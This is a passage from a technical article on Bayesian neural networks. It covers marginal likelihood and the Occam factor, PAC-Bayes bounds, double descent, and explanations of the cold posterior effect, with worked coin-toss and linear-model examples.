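| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.344 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00500 | 0.00497 |

In the first row, most of the improvement comes from the prior, and averaging removes only a further 0.047. In the second row, the prior is too weak to help the MAP estimate, so nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging. In the third row, 100 measurements have made the posterior so narrow that the choice of method hardly matters. Averaging is therefore most useful with little data and weak regularisation (any pull towards particular parameter values), and its benefit vanishes as the posterior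 narrows. Wilson makes the same point about networks. A flat prior can have a large effect on the average even though it doesn't change which setting is most probable.

In this example, averaging improves the width of the forecast but doesn't change its squared error. The same is true of any linear model with normal noise and a normal prior. In a neural network, averaging can also improve accuracy, as it did with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on clean CIFAR-10 images.

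### Ten tosses and two models

The marginal likelihood of a model, $p(D)$, is the probability of the data averaged over the model's prior. Take two models of a coin. One holds that the coin is fair and has no free parameter. The other holds that its bias is unknown, with a uniform prior. For a particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the fair-coin model has a marginal likelihood of $2^{-n}$, and the unknown-bias model has

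$$\int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^{n-h}\, d\theta = \frac{h!\,(n-h)!}{(n+1)!}$$

| Ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Best-fitting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 heads | 0.00098 | 0.00043 | 0.00119 |
| 9 heads | 0.00098 | 0.00909 | 0.03874 |

Comparing the models by their best fit would never favour the fair coin over the unknown bias, because the unknown-bias model also allows a bias of 0.5. The marginal likelihood can favour either model. With six heads it favours the fair coin by 2.3 to 1, and with nine heads it favours the unknown bias by about 9 to 1.

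The penalty for flexibility arises because each model's probabilities must sum to one. The fair-coin model gives all 1,024 possible sequences the same probability. The unknown-bias model gives more to the 112 sequences with at most two heads or at least eight, so it has less left for the other 912. The best-fit scores sum to 4.66 over all 1,024 sequences, because each one uses a bias chosen after the tosses.

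One can also compute the marginal likelihood one toss at a time. For nine heads followed by a tail, the unknown-bias model's successive forecasts give

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4} \cdots \frac{9}{10} \cdot \frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{110}$$

which is the 0.00909 in the table. Every factor is a forecast of a toss that the model has not yet seen, so fitting the noise in that toss cannot raise the score. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, uses this decomposition to explain the difference from leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each data point after fitting it to all the others. Cross-validation looks only at the last factor, averaged over different orderings of the data, whereas the marginal likelihood includes the forecasts made from scratch.

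The penalty can be very large even when both models fit the data perfectly. MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which follows the rule "add 4". It also follows a cubic rule that computes each number from the one before and gives −19.9 next. MacKay lets the starting number and the added integer range from −50 to 50, and gives the cubic rule three fractions with similarly broad ranges. The data then have probability 0.0001 under the additive rule and $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$ under the cubic one. If the two rules start out equally probable, the odds after four numbers are about forty million to one in favour of the additive rule.

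### The Occam factor

MacKay derives a general expression for this penalty from the Laplace approximation. Let $\hat w$ be the value at which $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ peaks, and let $A$ be minus the second derivative of its logarithm there. Near the peak,

$$p(D \mid w)\, p(w) \approx p(D \mid \hat w)\, p(\hat w)\, e^{-A(w - \hat w)^2/2}$$

The integral of the exponential is $\sqrt{2\pi/A}$, so

$$p(D) \approx p(D \mid \hat w) \times p(\hat w)\sqrt{2\pi/A}$$

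The first factor is the best-fit likelihood. The second is the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. If the prior is uniform over a range of width $\sigma_w$, then $p(\hat w) = 1/\sigma_w$. Writing $\sigma_{w|D}$ for $\sqrt{2\pi/A}$, which measures the width of the posterior, gives

$$\text{Occam factor} = \frac{\sigma_{w|D}}{\sigma_w}$$

This is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data.

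For six heads in ten tosses, $A = 10/(0.6 \times 0.4) = 41.7$ and the Occam factor is 0.388. Multiplying by the best-fit likelihood of 0.00119 gives 0.00046, close to the exact 0.00043. For nine heads the Occam factor is smaller, 0.238, because the data determine the bias more precisely. But the best-fitting bias makes the data 40 times as likely as the fair coin does, which more than offsets the smaller Occam factor.

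With $k$ parameters, $A$ becomes a matrix and the Occam factor becomes $p(\hat w)\,(2\pi)^{k/2}/\sqrt{\det A}$. If the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior in each of ten independent directions, the factor is $10^{-10}$, so the model's best-fit likelihood must be ten billion times higher than that of a rival without those parameters to match the rival's evidence. A direction that the data leave unconstrained contributes a factor of 1, so parameters that the data do not constrain add no penalty. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the penalty on a large network, where the likelihood is flat in most directions.

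MacKay (1991) proposed using this framework to compare network architectures and to set the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a network, however, the Laplace estimate describes only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, using data centred on $\sin w$ and a uniform prior on $w$. Widening the prior adds more values of $w$, at regular intervals, that fit the data equally well. The true marginal likelihood therefore stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling because it counts only one peak.

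### When the higher score goes to the worse model

Lotfi and colleagues also criticise the marginal likelihood itself. It measures how probable the training data were under the prior, but someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data. The marginal likelihood is a product of predictive probabilities, one for each data point given the points before it, so predictions made from almost no data count as much as later ones.

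The coin example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6 and 100 tosses give 60 heads. The unknown-bias model now forecasts 0.598 for the next toss, almost exactly right, while the fair-coin model still forecasts 0.5. Yet the marginal likelihood favours the fair coin by 1.1 to 1, because the unknown-bias model's early forecasts were poor and its better later forecasts have not yet offset them.

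Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early factors. Their conditional log marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(D_{\ge m} \mid D_{<m}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(D_i \mid D_{<i})$$

where $D_{<m}$ is the part of the data used only for learning. If each half of the 100 tosses contains 30 heads, scoring only the second half favours the unknown bias by 1.9 to 1.

One experiment used 100 noisy data points generated from a sum of waves with nine frequencies. A model with all nine frequencies predicted better than one with only three, but its log marginal likelihood was lower, at 28.9 compared with 53.8. If the models have equal prior probability, that difference means odds of about 65 billion to one against the better model. The conditional score, computed after training on 85 points, was higher for the nine-frequency model, at 28.9 compared with 11.45. The nine-frequency model predicted better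 once it had been trained on 50 points, but its marginal likelihood became higher only at 297 points.

This failure occurred because the prior gave all the coefficients the same variance, whereas the true coefficients shrank rapidly as the frequency rose. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior whose variance also shrank with frequency, it predicted well with both small and large datasets. The low marginal likelihood had correctly indicated a bad prior, but choosing the smaller model in response would have been a mistake.

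They then compared 25 image-classification networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test images. As the prior widened, this correlation became increasingly negative, although the width of the prior hardly affected accuracy. The conditional score correlated positively with accuracy throughout. These estimates relied on the Laplace approximation, so the approximation may have caused part of the problem, but the calculations for the waves were exact.

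The posterior minimises the sum of the expected negative log-likelihood and the KL divergence from the prior, and the minimum is minus the log marginal likelihood. The expected negative log-likelihood scores each parameter setting separately, so it does not measure how much averaging the predictions of varied networks cancels their errors. Choosing a model by its marginal likelihood can therefore give a different result from choosing the one whose averaged predictions are most accurate.

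Tuning the prior to maximise the marginal likelihood can also cause overfitting, as with the coin whose learned prior ruled out tails. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained it this way, and the model made confident, wrong predictions outside the range of the data. Tuning with the conditional marginal likelihood has the same problem, because it still fits the prior to the points being scored.

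The blog post *On Bayesian Model Selection* notes that the conditional score is closely related to cross-validation and questions whether it improves on an ordinary validation loss, the loss on held-out data. Its author had found that the first version of the network experiment mistakenly computed a validation loss. In the corrected results, the validation loss of the averaged predictions still tracked test accuracy better than the conditional score did. The post also simulates a linear regression with 64 input variables and three candidate priors. In this simulation, the full marginal likelihood did not identify the best model, and a conditional score based on half the data did so only after 400 of the 500 examples were in use.

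Lotfi and colleagues replied that the error affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected results led to the same conclusion, and that they had never proposed to replace cross-validation. Their criticism of the marginal likelihood still holds, since the exact experiments don't depend on the code in question. For choosing among a few networks, a validation set is simpler and seems to work at least as well as the conditional score. The case for the conditional score is stronger when there are thousands of prior settings to tune, because one can adjust them all at once by following its gradient. In such a task, with networks that supply the features for a Gaussian process, it gave better predictions than the full marginal likelihood when there were few training examples, and the gap closed as the data grew.

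### What a PAC-Bayes bound promises

Like the marginal likelihood, PAC-Bayes theory combines fit to the data with distance from a prior, but it gives a guarantee even when the prior is wrong. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An early bound by David McAllester, from 1999, covers losses between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. As Lotfi and colleagues present it, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n - 1}}$$

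Here $p$ is a prior fixed before seeing the data, and $q$ is any distribution over the parameters. $q$ may depend on the data and need not be the Bayesian posterior. $\hat R(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $R(w)$ is the expected loss on new ones. If all the examples come independently from the same source, the inequality holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, $\delta$ is 0.05, and networks drawn from $q$ misclassify 3 per cent of the training data on average. If the KL divergence is 5,000, the square root is 0.224, so the expected error on new data is at most 25.4 per cent. If the KL divergence is 100,000, the square root reaches 1, so the bound is useless. In a network of ten million weights, that divergence averages only 0.01 per weight.

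The calibration guarantee for posterior averaging assumed that the true parameters came from the prior. The PAC-Bayes bound does not need this assumption; it still holds with a bad prior, but is looser. The bound applies to the average loss of networks drawn at random from $q$, not to the loss of their averaged prediction. It also requires a single prior chosen in advance. Comparing $k$ priors adds $\ln k$ to the KL divergence, which is small even for a million priors (13.8), but tuning a prior continuously to the training data removes the guarantee.

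Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that a PAC-Bayes bound can be informative for a real network with more weights than training examples. Wilson and Izmailov report that the 2017 bound was informative for a two-class version of the handwritten digits and became useless when the labels were random, as it should, since no network can generalise from random labels. But PAC-Bayes bounds are a poor guide to designing networks. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the tightest bounds usually require severely compressing the network, which makes its predictions worse, while adding parameters typically improves predictions and loosens the bound.

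### Networks that fit the noise and still generalise

Large networks often fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and still predict well. The review *Deep learning* (2021) calls this benign overfitting. It uses "overfitting" in the literal sense of fitting the data too closely, and treats poor predictions as a possible consequence. This leaves open how much harm overfitting does, and so how much posterior averaging could help.

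As a model grows, its test error often falls, then rises as the model starts to fit noise, then falls again once the model is large enough to fit all the training data easily. This pattern is called double descent. The peak lies near the size at which the model can first fit the training data perfectly.

A linear model with a single training example shows why. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the output is their weighted sum plus noise of variance 1. With one input $x$, only one weight fits the example exactly, and its error is the noise divided by $x$. Since $x$ may be close to zero, the expected squared error is infinite. With more than one input, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the set with the smallest weights. With $k \geq 3$ inputs, the noise then adds an average of $1/(k-2)$ to the squared error on a new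 input, which is 1 for three inputs and 0.01 for 102. The model still reproduces the noisy example perfectly, but both the noise and the signal are spread thinly over many weights, so a large model predicts well only if something steers the fit toward the right pattern.

A normal prior with variance 1 on each weight removes the infinite peak. With one input, the estimated weight changes by $x/(x^2 + 1)$ for each unit of noise, which is never more than one half. The MAP estimate and the posterior mean are identical here, so the improvement comes from the prior rather than posterior averaging. Wilson and Izmailov mention a similar finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that a well-tuned penalty on the weights can mitigate double descent.

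Wilson and Izmailov nevertheless expect averaging to help in networks. They ask readers whether they would fit monthly airline passenger numbers with a straight line, a cubic or a polynomial of degree 10,000. Most people choose one of the first two because they fear overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov prefer the polynomial of degree 10,000, because it can represent the truth more closely and because one's beliefs about air travel should not depend on how many months of data one has. Choosing it is safe only with a prior that favours simple curves. If that prior is right, the guarantee about log loss implies that the large model cannot do worse on average than a smaller one.

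They tested this prediction with an 18-layer network of varying width on CIFAR-100. Ordinary training showed double descent, most clearly after they randomly reshuffled 20 per cent of the labels. SWAG, which averages around one mode of the posterior, reduced the peak but did not remove it when the labels were noisy. With MultiSWAG, which averages over several modes, test error and negative log-likelihood improved steadily as the network widened. Adding more modes reduced the error further.

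The experiment is good evidence that averaging can remove harm seen in a single network. It is weaker evidence that Bayes' rule is responsible, because separately trained networks fit noise in different ways, and averaging any set of them cancels some of the resulting errors. It also doesn't show that averaging is necessary, because a tuned penalty can have a similar effect.

Later work has made double descent look less mysterious. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95 per cent of it, and says the open problem is predicting when fitting noise is harmful. It adds that many practical cases fall between harmful and benign, though much closer to benign. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) attributes the second fall in error to the prior that each model size places on its parameters, which acts as hidden regularisation. *Deep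 Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces both benign overfitting and double descent with simple linear models, and explains them by a "soft" inductive bias, which favours some solutions without ruling out the others.

According to all these accounts, a preference for some of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly over others protects large networks from the worst overfitting, and ordinary training can supply that preference without a posterior. More than one perfect fit still remains, so averaging can help where the remaining solutions disagree, especially when the labels are noisy or the network is barely large enough to fit them.

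## Why do artificially sharpened posteriors often predict better?

Posterior averaging should weight each parameter setting according to the evidence for it. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported that two ordinary networks predicted better when they sharpened the posterior, which overstates that evidence. They named this the cold posterior effect. Researchers have since attributed it variously to the training images, the labels, the prior and the approximation to the posterior, and some experiments support each explanation.

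### Cooling the posterior and tempering the likelihood

To change the temperature of a posterior, one raises it to the power $1/T$ and rescales it so that the probabilities again total one:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[\,p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\,\bigr]^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which is more concentrated, and as $T$ approaches 0 only the most probable settings remain. A temperature above 1 gives a warm posterior, which is more spread out. Variational methods usually apply the power to the likelihood alone:

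$$p_{\text{temp}}(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{1/T}\, p(w)$$

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) distinguishes tempered posteriors from cold ones. At $T = 0.1$, each training example counts ten times in both, but cooling also sharpens the prior.

The coin landed heads three times in three tosses, and the prior leans mildly towards fair coins. The ordinary posterior peaks at a bias of 0.8 and gives heads a probability of 0.714 on the next toss. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ narrows the posterior around the same peak, which raises that probability to 0.788. Tempering to $T = 0.1$ counts the three heads as thirty but leaves the prior unchanged, which moves the peak to 0.97 and the probability to 0.941.

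With the normal priors common in neural networks, cooling the whole posterior differs from tempering just the likelihood only in the width of the prior. Cooling multiplies the prior variance by $T$, so cooling to $T = 0.1$ with a prior variance of 1 gives the same posterior as tempering just the likelihood to $T = 0.1$ with a prior variance of 0.1.

Neither operation is related to temperature scaling, which rescales the output scores of a finished classifier. Statisticians had mostly studied flattening the posterior rather than sharpening it. For example, the SafeBayes correction for misspecified regression amounted to tempering at about $T = 2.5$ in one experiment.

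### A posterior that lost to a single network

Wenzel and colleagues studied a 20-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and another network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They sampled both posteriors at many temperatures with a minibatch method related to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At $T = 1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained normally. For the photographs, accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) clearly improved once $T$ fell below $0.1$, and the average still beat the single network at $T = 0.0001$. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved the expected calibration error (ECE).

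This looked like evidence against the Bayesian model. If the prior and the likelihood are right and the computation is exact, the guarantee about log loss implies that cooling cannot improve predictions on average. A temperature of 0.01 also clearly overstates the evidence, because it weights 50,000 photographs as if there were five million.

Yet the practice was common. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that sampled the posteriors of deep networks at a temperature of 1/5 or lower, two of which first did so by accident. They knew of no published work in which a deep Bayesian network performed well at $T = 1$. They questioned the use of approximating the true posterior more accurately if that posterior is itself poor.

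They then looked for the cause. The sampler seemed sound. On small networks with data simulated from the prior, it agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both methods predicted best at $T = 1$. The best temperature was below 1 for all minibatch sizes tested, from 32 to 256 images, and the ordinary posterior still predicted worse than the sharpened one after extrapolating to an infinite number of samples.

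The prior seemed a more likely cause. Any one network drawn from it gave high probability to the same few classes for every photograph. In fully connected networks, the benefit of sharpening also grew with depth and width. But changing the prior variance of the image classifier did not remove the benefit, and Wenzel and colleagues did not determine its cause.

### Random crops and flips

Izmailov and colleagues, however, used HMC and found that cold posteriors weren't needed for near-optimal predictions and could even make them worse. They concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of data augmentation, which their study had left out.

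Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out how augmentation could produce it. At each step, a minibatch sampler computes the gradient from one randomly altered copy of each image in the batch. Let $t_1, \dots, t_K$ be the possible alterations. Averaged over the random choices, the sampler follows the gradient of

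$$p_{\text{aug}}(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{K} p\bigl(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w\bigr)^{1/K}$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. Every altered copy counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. Compared with the posterior for a dataset that contains all the copies, the likelihood has a temperature of $K$, and tempering to $T = 1/K$ would cancel it. Wenzel and colleagues padded each photograph by four pixels on every side, cropped it at random to its original size and mirrored some of the results. That allows $9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$ copies, so cancelling the softening completely would take a temperature of about 0.006.

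Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that complete cancellation goes too far. If the alterations left the image unchanged, all $K$ copies together would contain the evidence of one observation, so each should have a weight of $1/K$. Each copy should have full weight only if the network's predictions for the copies are independent. Predictions for shifted photographs of the same dog are neither identical nor independent, so on this account the best temperature should lie between $1/K$ and 1.

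Several studies with minibatch samplers have confirmed that augmentation can cause the effect, but the softened likelihood may not be the only reason. Nabarro and colleagues derived a proper likelihood for augmented data, which averages the network's predictions over the altered copies, and *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the effect persisted. Kapoor and colleagues derived another proper likelihood but found that it was much harder to sample from and gave no significant benefit.

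Giving up augmentation would also not be worth the loss in accuracy. The HMC average reached 89.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 without it, while Wenzel and colleagues' single network reached 92.2 per cent with it. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained on different numbers of photographs, but it shows why engineers would rather keep augmentation and adjust the temperature.

The film reviews are harder to fit into this explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment them. Izmailov and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on the reviews either, but they used a different sampler and a much narrower prior, with variance 1/40 instead of 1. Cooling the wider prior to a temperature between 0.01 and 0.2 reduces its variance to between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that includes 1/40. Cooling may therefore have helped on the reviews partly by correcting the prior's width. Wenzel and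 colleagues varied that width only for the photographs.

### Labels on which everyone agreed

Aitchison mostly blames the likelihood. The usual likelihood treats each label as one person's answer, but the makers of image datasets discard ambiguous pictures. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and the dataset's creator then checked every label himself.

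In Aitchison's model, $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If one labeller says "cat" with probability $p$, all $S$ say it with probability $p^S$. The likelihood of a retained image is therefore the ordinary one raised to the power $S$, as in tempering to $T = 1/S$. If one parameter setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single "cat" label favours the first setting by 1.5 to 1, while agreement on "cat" among three labellers favours it by 3.4 to 1.

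The model also resolves Wenzel and colleagues' objection to tempering, which is that a likelihood raised to a power is not valid because its probabilities no longer sum to one. Under the setting that gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, three labellers agree on "cat" with probability 0.729 and on "dog" with probability 0.001. The remaining 0.27 is the probability that they disagree, in which case the image is left out of the dataset.

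A complete treatment would include the discarded images, but standard datasets do not record them. In simulations where Aitchison kept these images and used the correct likelihood, $T = 1$ was best. When he dropped them and used the single-labeller likelihood, as engineers do, the best temperature fell to roughly $1/S$.

His most direct test used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. He made one dataset from the 12,500 images with the most agreement and another from 12,500 images picked at random, and trained on 2,500 from each. Cooling changed the test error and the log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images, but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones. Both datasets used rotated copies of the images, so augmentation might explain the effect that remained in the random set, but it doesn't obviously explain the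 difference between the two. However, selecting for agreement also makes the images easier to classify, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the labelling process.

A second experiment used about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training on one label per image produced a very large cold posterior effect, and training on all 50 nearly eliminated it. Aitchison notes that 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is very close to tempering. He intends this similarity, since a Bayesian should condition on all the labels. But the result would be much the same if the likelihood had been too weak for some other reason.

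Aitchison also replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The effect shrank as the noise increased and eventually reversed, so that temperatures near 1 became best. He takes this as evidence against a faulty prior as the cause, because label noise should barely affect whether a prior on the weights is good.

Aitchison also found an extremely strong benefit from tempering in MAP training, where there is no spread to reduce, using an 18-layer network without batch normalisation. Cooling the whole posterior cannot change a MAP estimate, because it leaves the peak where it was. Tempering moves the peak by giving the data more weight relative to the prior. At least in that network, then, the benefit came from a better balance between prior and likelihood, not from averaging over fewer settings.

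### How much noise does a classifier assume?

Kapoor and colleagues generalize the criticism of the likelihood. A regression model with a normal likelihood has an explicit noise variance, and tempering the likelihood to $T$ multiplies that variance by $T$. If an engineer assumes a variance of 1 when the true value is 0.1, tempering to $T = 0.1$ gives the correct posterior. Adlam and colleagues showed that misjudged noise can cause a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression even with exact inference.

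A standard classifier has no such setting, so engineers use the same likelihood whether the labels are clean or full of mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues estimate how much noise this likelihood implies. Suppose the prior treats all combinations of class probabilities for a training image as equally likely. After one label, the average probability of the labelled class is

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

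where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes and $T = 1$ this is 2/3, the forecast for a coin after a single head. With 100 classes it is only 2 per cent, for an image whose label is in the training data. Tempering to $T = 0.01$ counts the label 100 times and raises the figure to 50.5 per cent. A real prior on weights doesn't treat all combinations as equally likely, so the calculation says more about the direction of the problem than its size.

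Changing the prior on the class probabilities gives the same 50.5 per cent at $T = 1$. The uniform prior is equivalent to starting with one observation of each class. Starting each class at 0.01 instead encodes a belief that every training image clearly belongs to some class, without specifying which. Kapoor and colleagues call this a noisy Dirichlet model. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the standard likelihood gave its best predictions at $T = 0.001$. The noisy Dirichlet model came close to its best performance at $T = 1$, and its performance hardly varied with temperature.

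This is good evidence that a valid Bayesian model can do without cooling, even with augmentation. It replaces the temperature with another adjustable number, but this one represents how reliable one believes the labels to be. The experiment is less informative about how much of the original effect came from label noise and how much from augmentation, since the new prior compensates for both.

### Priors taken from trained networks

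Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, tested the prior by replacing it with a more realistic one. They first trained ordinary networks without any penalty on the weights. In fully connected networks, extreme weights were more common than in a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights in a filter were strongly correlated. They then built priors with these features and sampled the posteriors at several temperatures.

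For fully connected networks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, heavy-tailed priors lowered the error in nearly all cases and removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. They made calibration worse on the digits but better on the clothing. In deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, correlated priors also improved the predictions, but the cold posterior effect became slightly stronger.

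Kapoor and colleagues object that the original effect in the fully connected networks was tiny, about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on the clothing pictures, and mostly absent from the calibration results. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong likelihood or augmentation could explain what they saw in the convolutional networks. Changing the prior's shape also made little difference in the HMC study. So a poor prior can cause a small effect in simple networks, but there is only weak evidence that it causes the large effect in image classifiers. The results on film reviews suggest that the prior's width is a separate matter.

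### The film reviews again

Duffield and colleagues compared approximations on the film reviews, using 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. They used the same type of network as Wenzel and colleagues, with 2.7 million parameters, and the narrower prior variance of 1/40. They tested several versions of the Laplace approximation and variational inference, all with diagonal covariance, and two forms of a minibatch sampler with momentum. One form took 27 samples from a single long chain, while the other ran 35 shorter chains in parallel and kept only the last setting of each. They repeated every method with five random seeds.

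The normal approximations showed a strong cold posterior effect, with much better test losses below $T = 1$, while the samplers showed only a very mild one. Both the samplers and variational inference could clearly beat a MAP estimate. Cooling the parallel chains far enough turns the method into an ordinary deep ensemble, and this made the predictions worse.

Since every method had the same prior, likelihood and data, the differences in their results must come from the approximations. Duffield and colleagues conclude that the effect comes more from crude approximations than from Bayesian learning itself. That conclusion is reasonable for this network, but it doesn't explain why Wenzel and colleagues found a strong effect on the reviews with a similar sampler. The change in prior variance is the most obvious possible explanation. The experiment also didn't cover augmented images.

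### Two weights and nine data points

A crude approximation makes cooling helpful only if it is too wide. Mean-field inference could be such an approximation, even though statisticians generally regard it as too narrow. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be too narrow for the weights and too wide for the predictions that matter.

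Consider a linear model with two weights, $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ plus noise. The prior variance of each weight is 1, the noise variance is 1, and both are correct. All nine data points have the input $x = (1, 1)$, so they provide information about the sum of the weights but none about the difference. The inverse of the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ is the prior's contribution plus that of the data:

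$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 9\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{19}\begin{pmatrix} 10 & -9 \\ -9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an input $x$, the epistemic variance of the prediction is $x^\top \Sigma\, x$. At $(1, 1)$ this is $2/19$, or about 0.105. At $(1, -1)$ it is 2, the same as before any data.

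Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent. The best independent normal distribution has the correct mean, and each variance is one divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$, here 1/10. This is the variance each weight would have if the other were known. The exact variance of each weight is 10/19, or about 0.526, so the approximation is much too narrow for the weights. But it gives the predictions at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ the same variance, 0.2, which is almost twice the correct value at $(1, 1)$ and a tenth of the correct value at $(1, -1)$.

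Cooling this approximation multiplies its variances by $T$ and leaves its mean unchanged. A temperature of $0.105/0.2$, or about 0.53, therefore reproduces the exact prediction at $(1, 1)$. Reproducing the exact prediction at $(1, -1)$ requires a temperature of 10.

More weights make the mismatch at the familiar input worse. Suppose there are 1,000 weights and the nine data points again share one input, which has the same length as before and all entries equal. The unfamiliar input is the same except that half of its entries have their signs reversed.

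| Weights | Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Familiar | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Unfamiliar | 2.000 | 0.200 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Familiar | 0.105 | 1.965 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | Unfamiliar | 2.000 | 1.965 | 1.02 |

With 1,000 weights, the mean-field variance at the familiar input is almost the prior's value of 2, as though there were hardly any data. The data provide information about one combination of weights, but an approximation without correlations can only represent it by slightly reducing the variance of each weight.

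The example also shows how a Bayesian method can predict worse than a point estimate. At the familiar input with 1,000 weights, the mean-field forecast has an expected log loss 0.180 higher than the exact posterior's. The loss of a MAP estimate, which ignores epistemic uncertainty, is only 0.003 higher. The ranking reverses at the unfamiliar input, where the excess loss is 0.451 for the MAP estimate and almost zero for mean-field inference.

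Odgers and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for all linear models with normal noise and the same prior variance for every weight. The mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact variance. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages exactly 1 across the posterior's principal directions, so if the mean-field posterior is too wide in some directions, it must be too narrow in others. In the example with two weights, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1.

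They checked the prediction on standard regression datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features, for which the exact posterior is available. By every measure of distance they tried, inputs like the training data needed a temperature below 1 to match the exact predictions, and unfamiliar inputs always needed a higher temperature, often above 1. There is less evidence for actual neural networks. They trained two networks on a simple wave with IVON, a mean-field method. The network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals around the data than the one with 16, which fits Coker and colleagues' finding about very wide mean-field networks.

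### Seven methods and four priors

Cheng and colleagues compared seven practical approximations to the posterior: two mean-field algorithms (Bayes by Backprop and IVON), the linearised Laplace approximation and four kinds of ensemble whose members repel one another. They crossed these with four families of prior, from the normal to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and with temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They trained convolutional networks on the digits and the clothing pictures, and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, all without augmentation.

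The inference method greatly affected accuracy, calibration and the benefit of cooling, while the family of the prior made almost no difference. Both mean-field algorithms had a pronounced cold posterior effect and predicted worst even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation had good NLL but poor ECE. The repulsive ensembles performed best, often matching or beating ordinary training. Temperature had little effect on those that repel in weight space and slightly more on those that repel in their outputs.

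This is consistent with the results of Fortuin and colleagues, who found that heavy-tailed priors helped when they used a sampler, but that the prior made little difference in additional tests with mean-field inference. The simplest explanation is that the errors from a rough approximation are large enough to hide the effect of the prior's shape.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then trying other simple priors. This advice rests on a limited comparison. They fixed the width of each prior, so they tested the effect of its shape but not its scale. They had a small tuning budget and chose learning rates by accuracy, which may not suit calibration. They tried no temperature above 1, so they could not have found a benefit from a warm posterior. And without a sampler like HMC as a reference, they can't tell whether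 the best methods did well because they were close to the exact posterior or for some other reason.

### Reading a low temperature

The cold posterior effect is consistent with Bayes' rule. Whenever researchers generated data from the model itself and computed the posterior accurately, $T = 1$ predicted best. If a temperature below 1 predicts better, the prior, the likelihood or the approximation is wrong for the task, but the effect alone doesn't identify which, because any of the three can cause it. Data augmentation and curation cause it through the likelihood, and they are so common that the effect will often appear in practice even with a good sampler.

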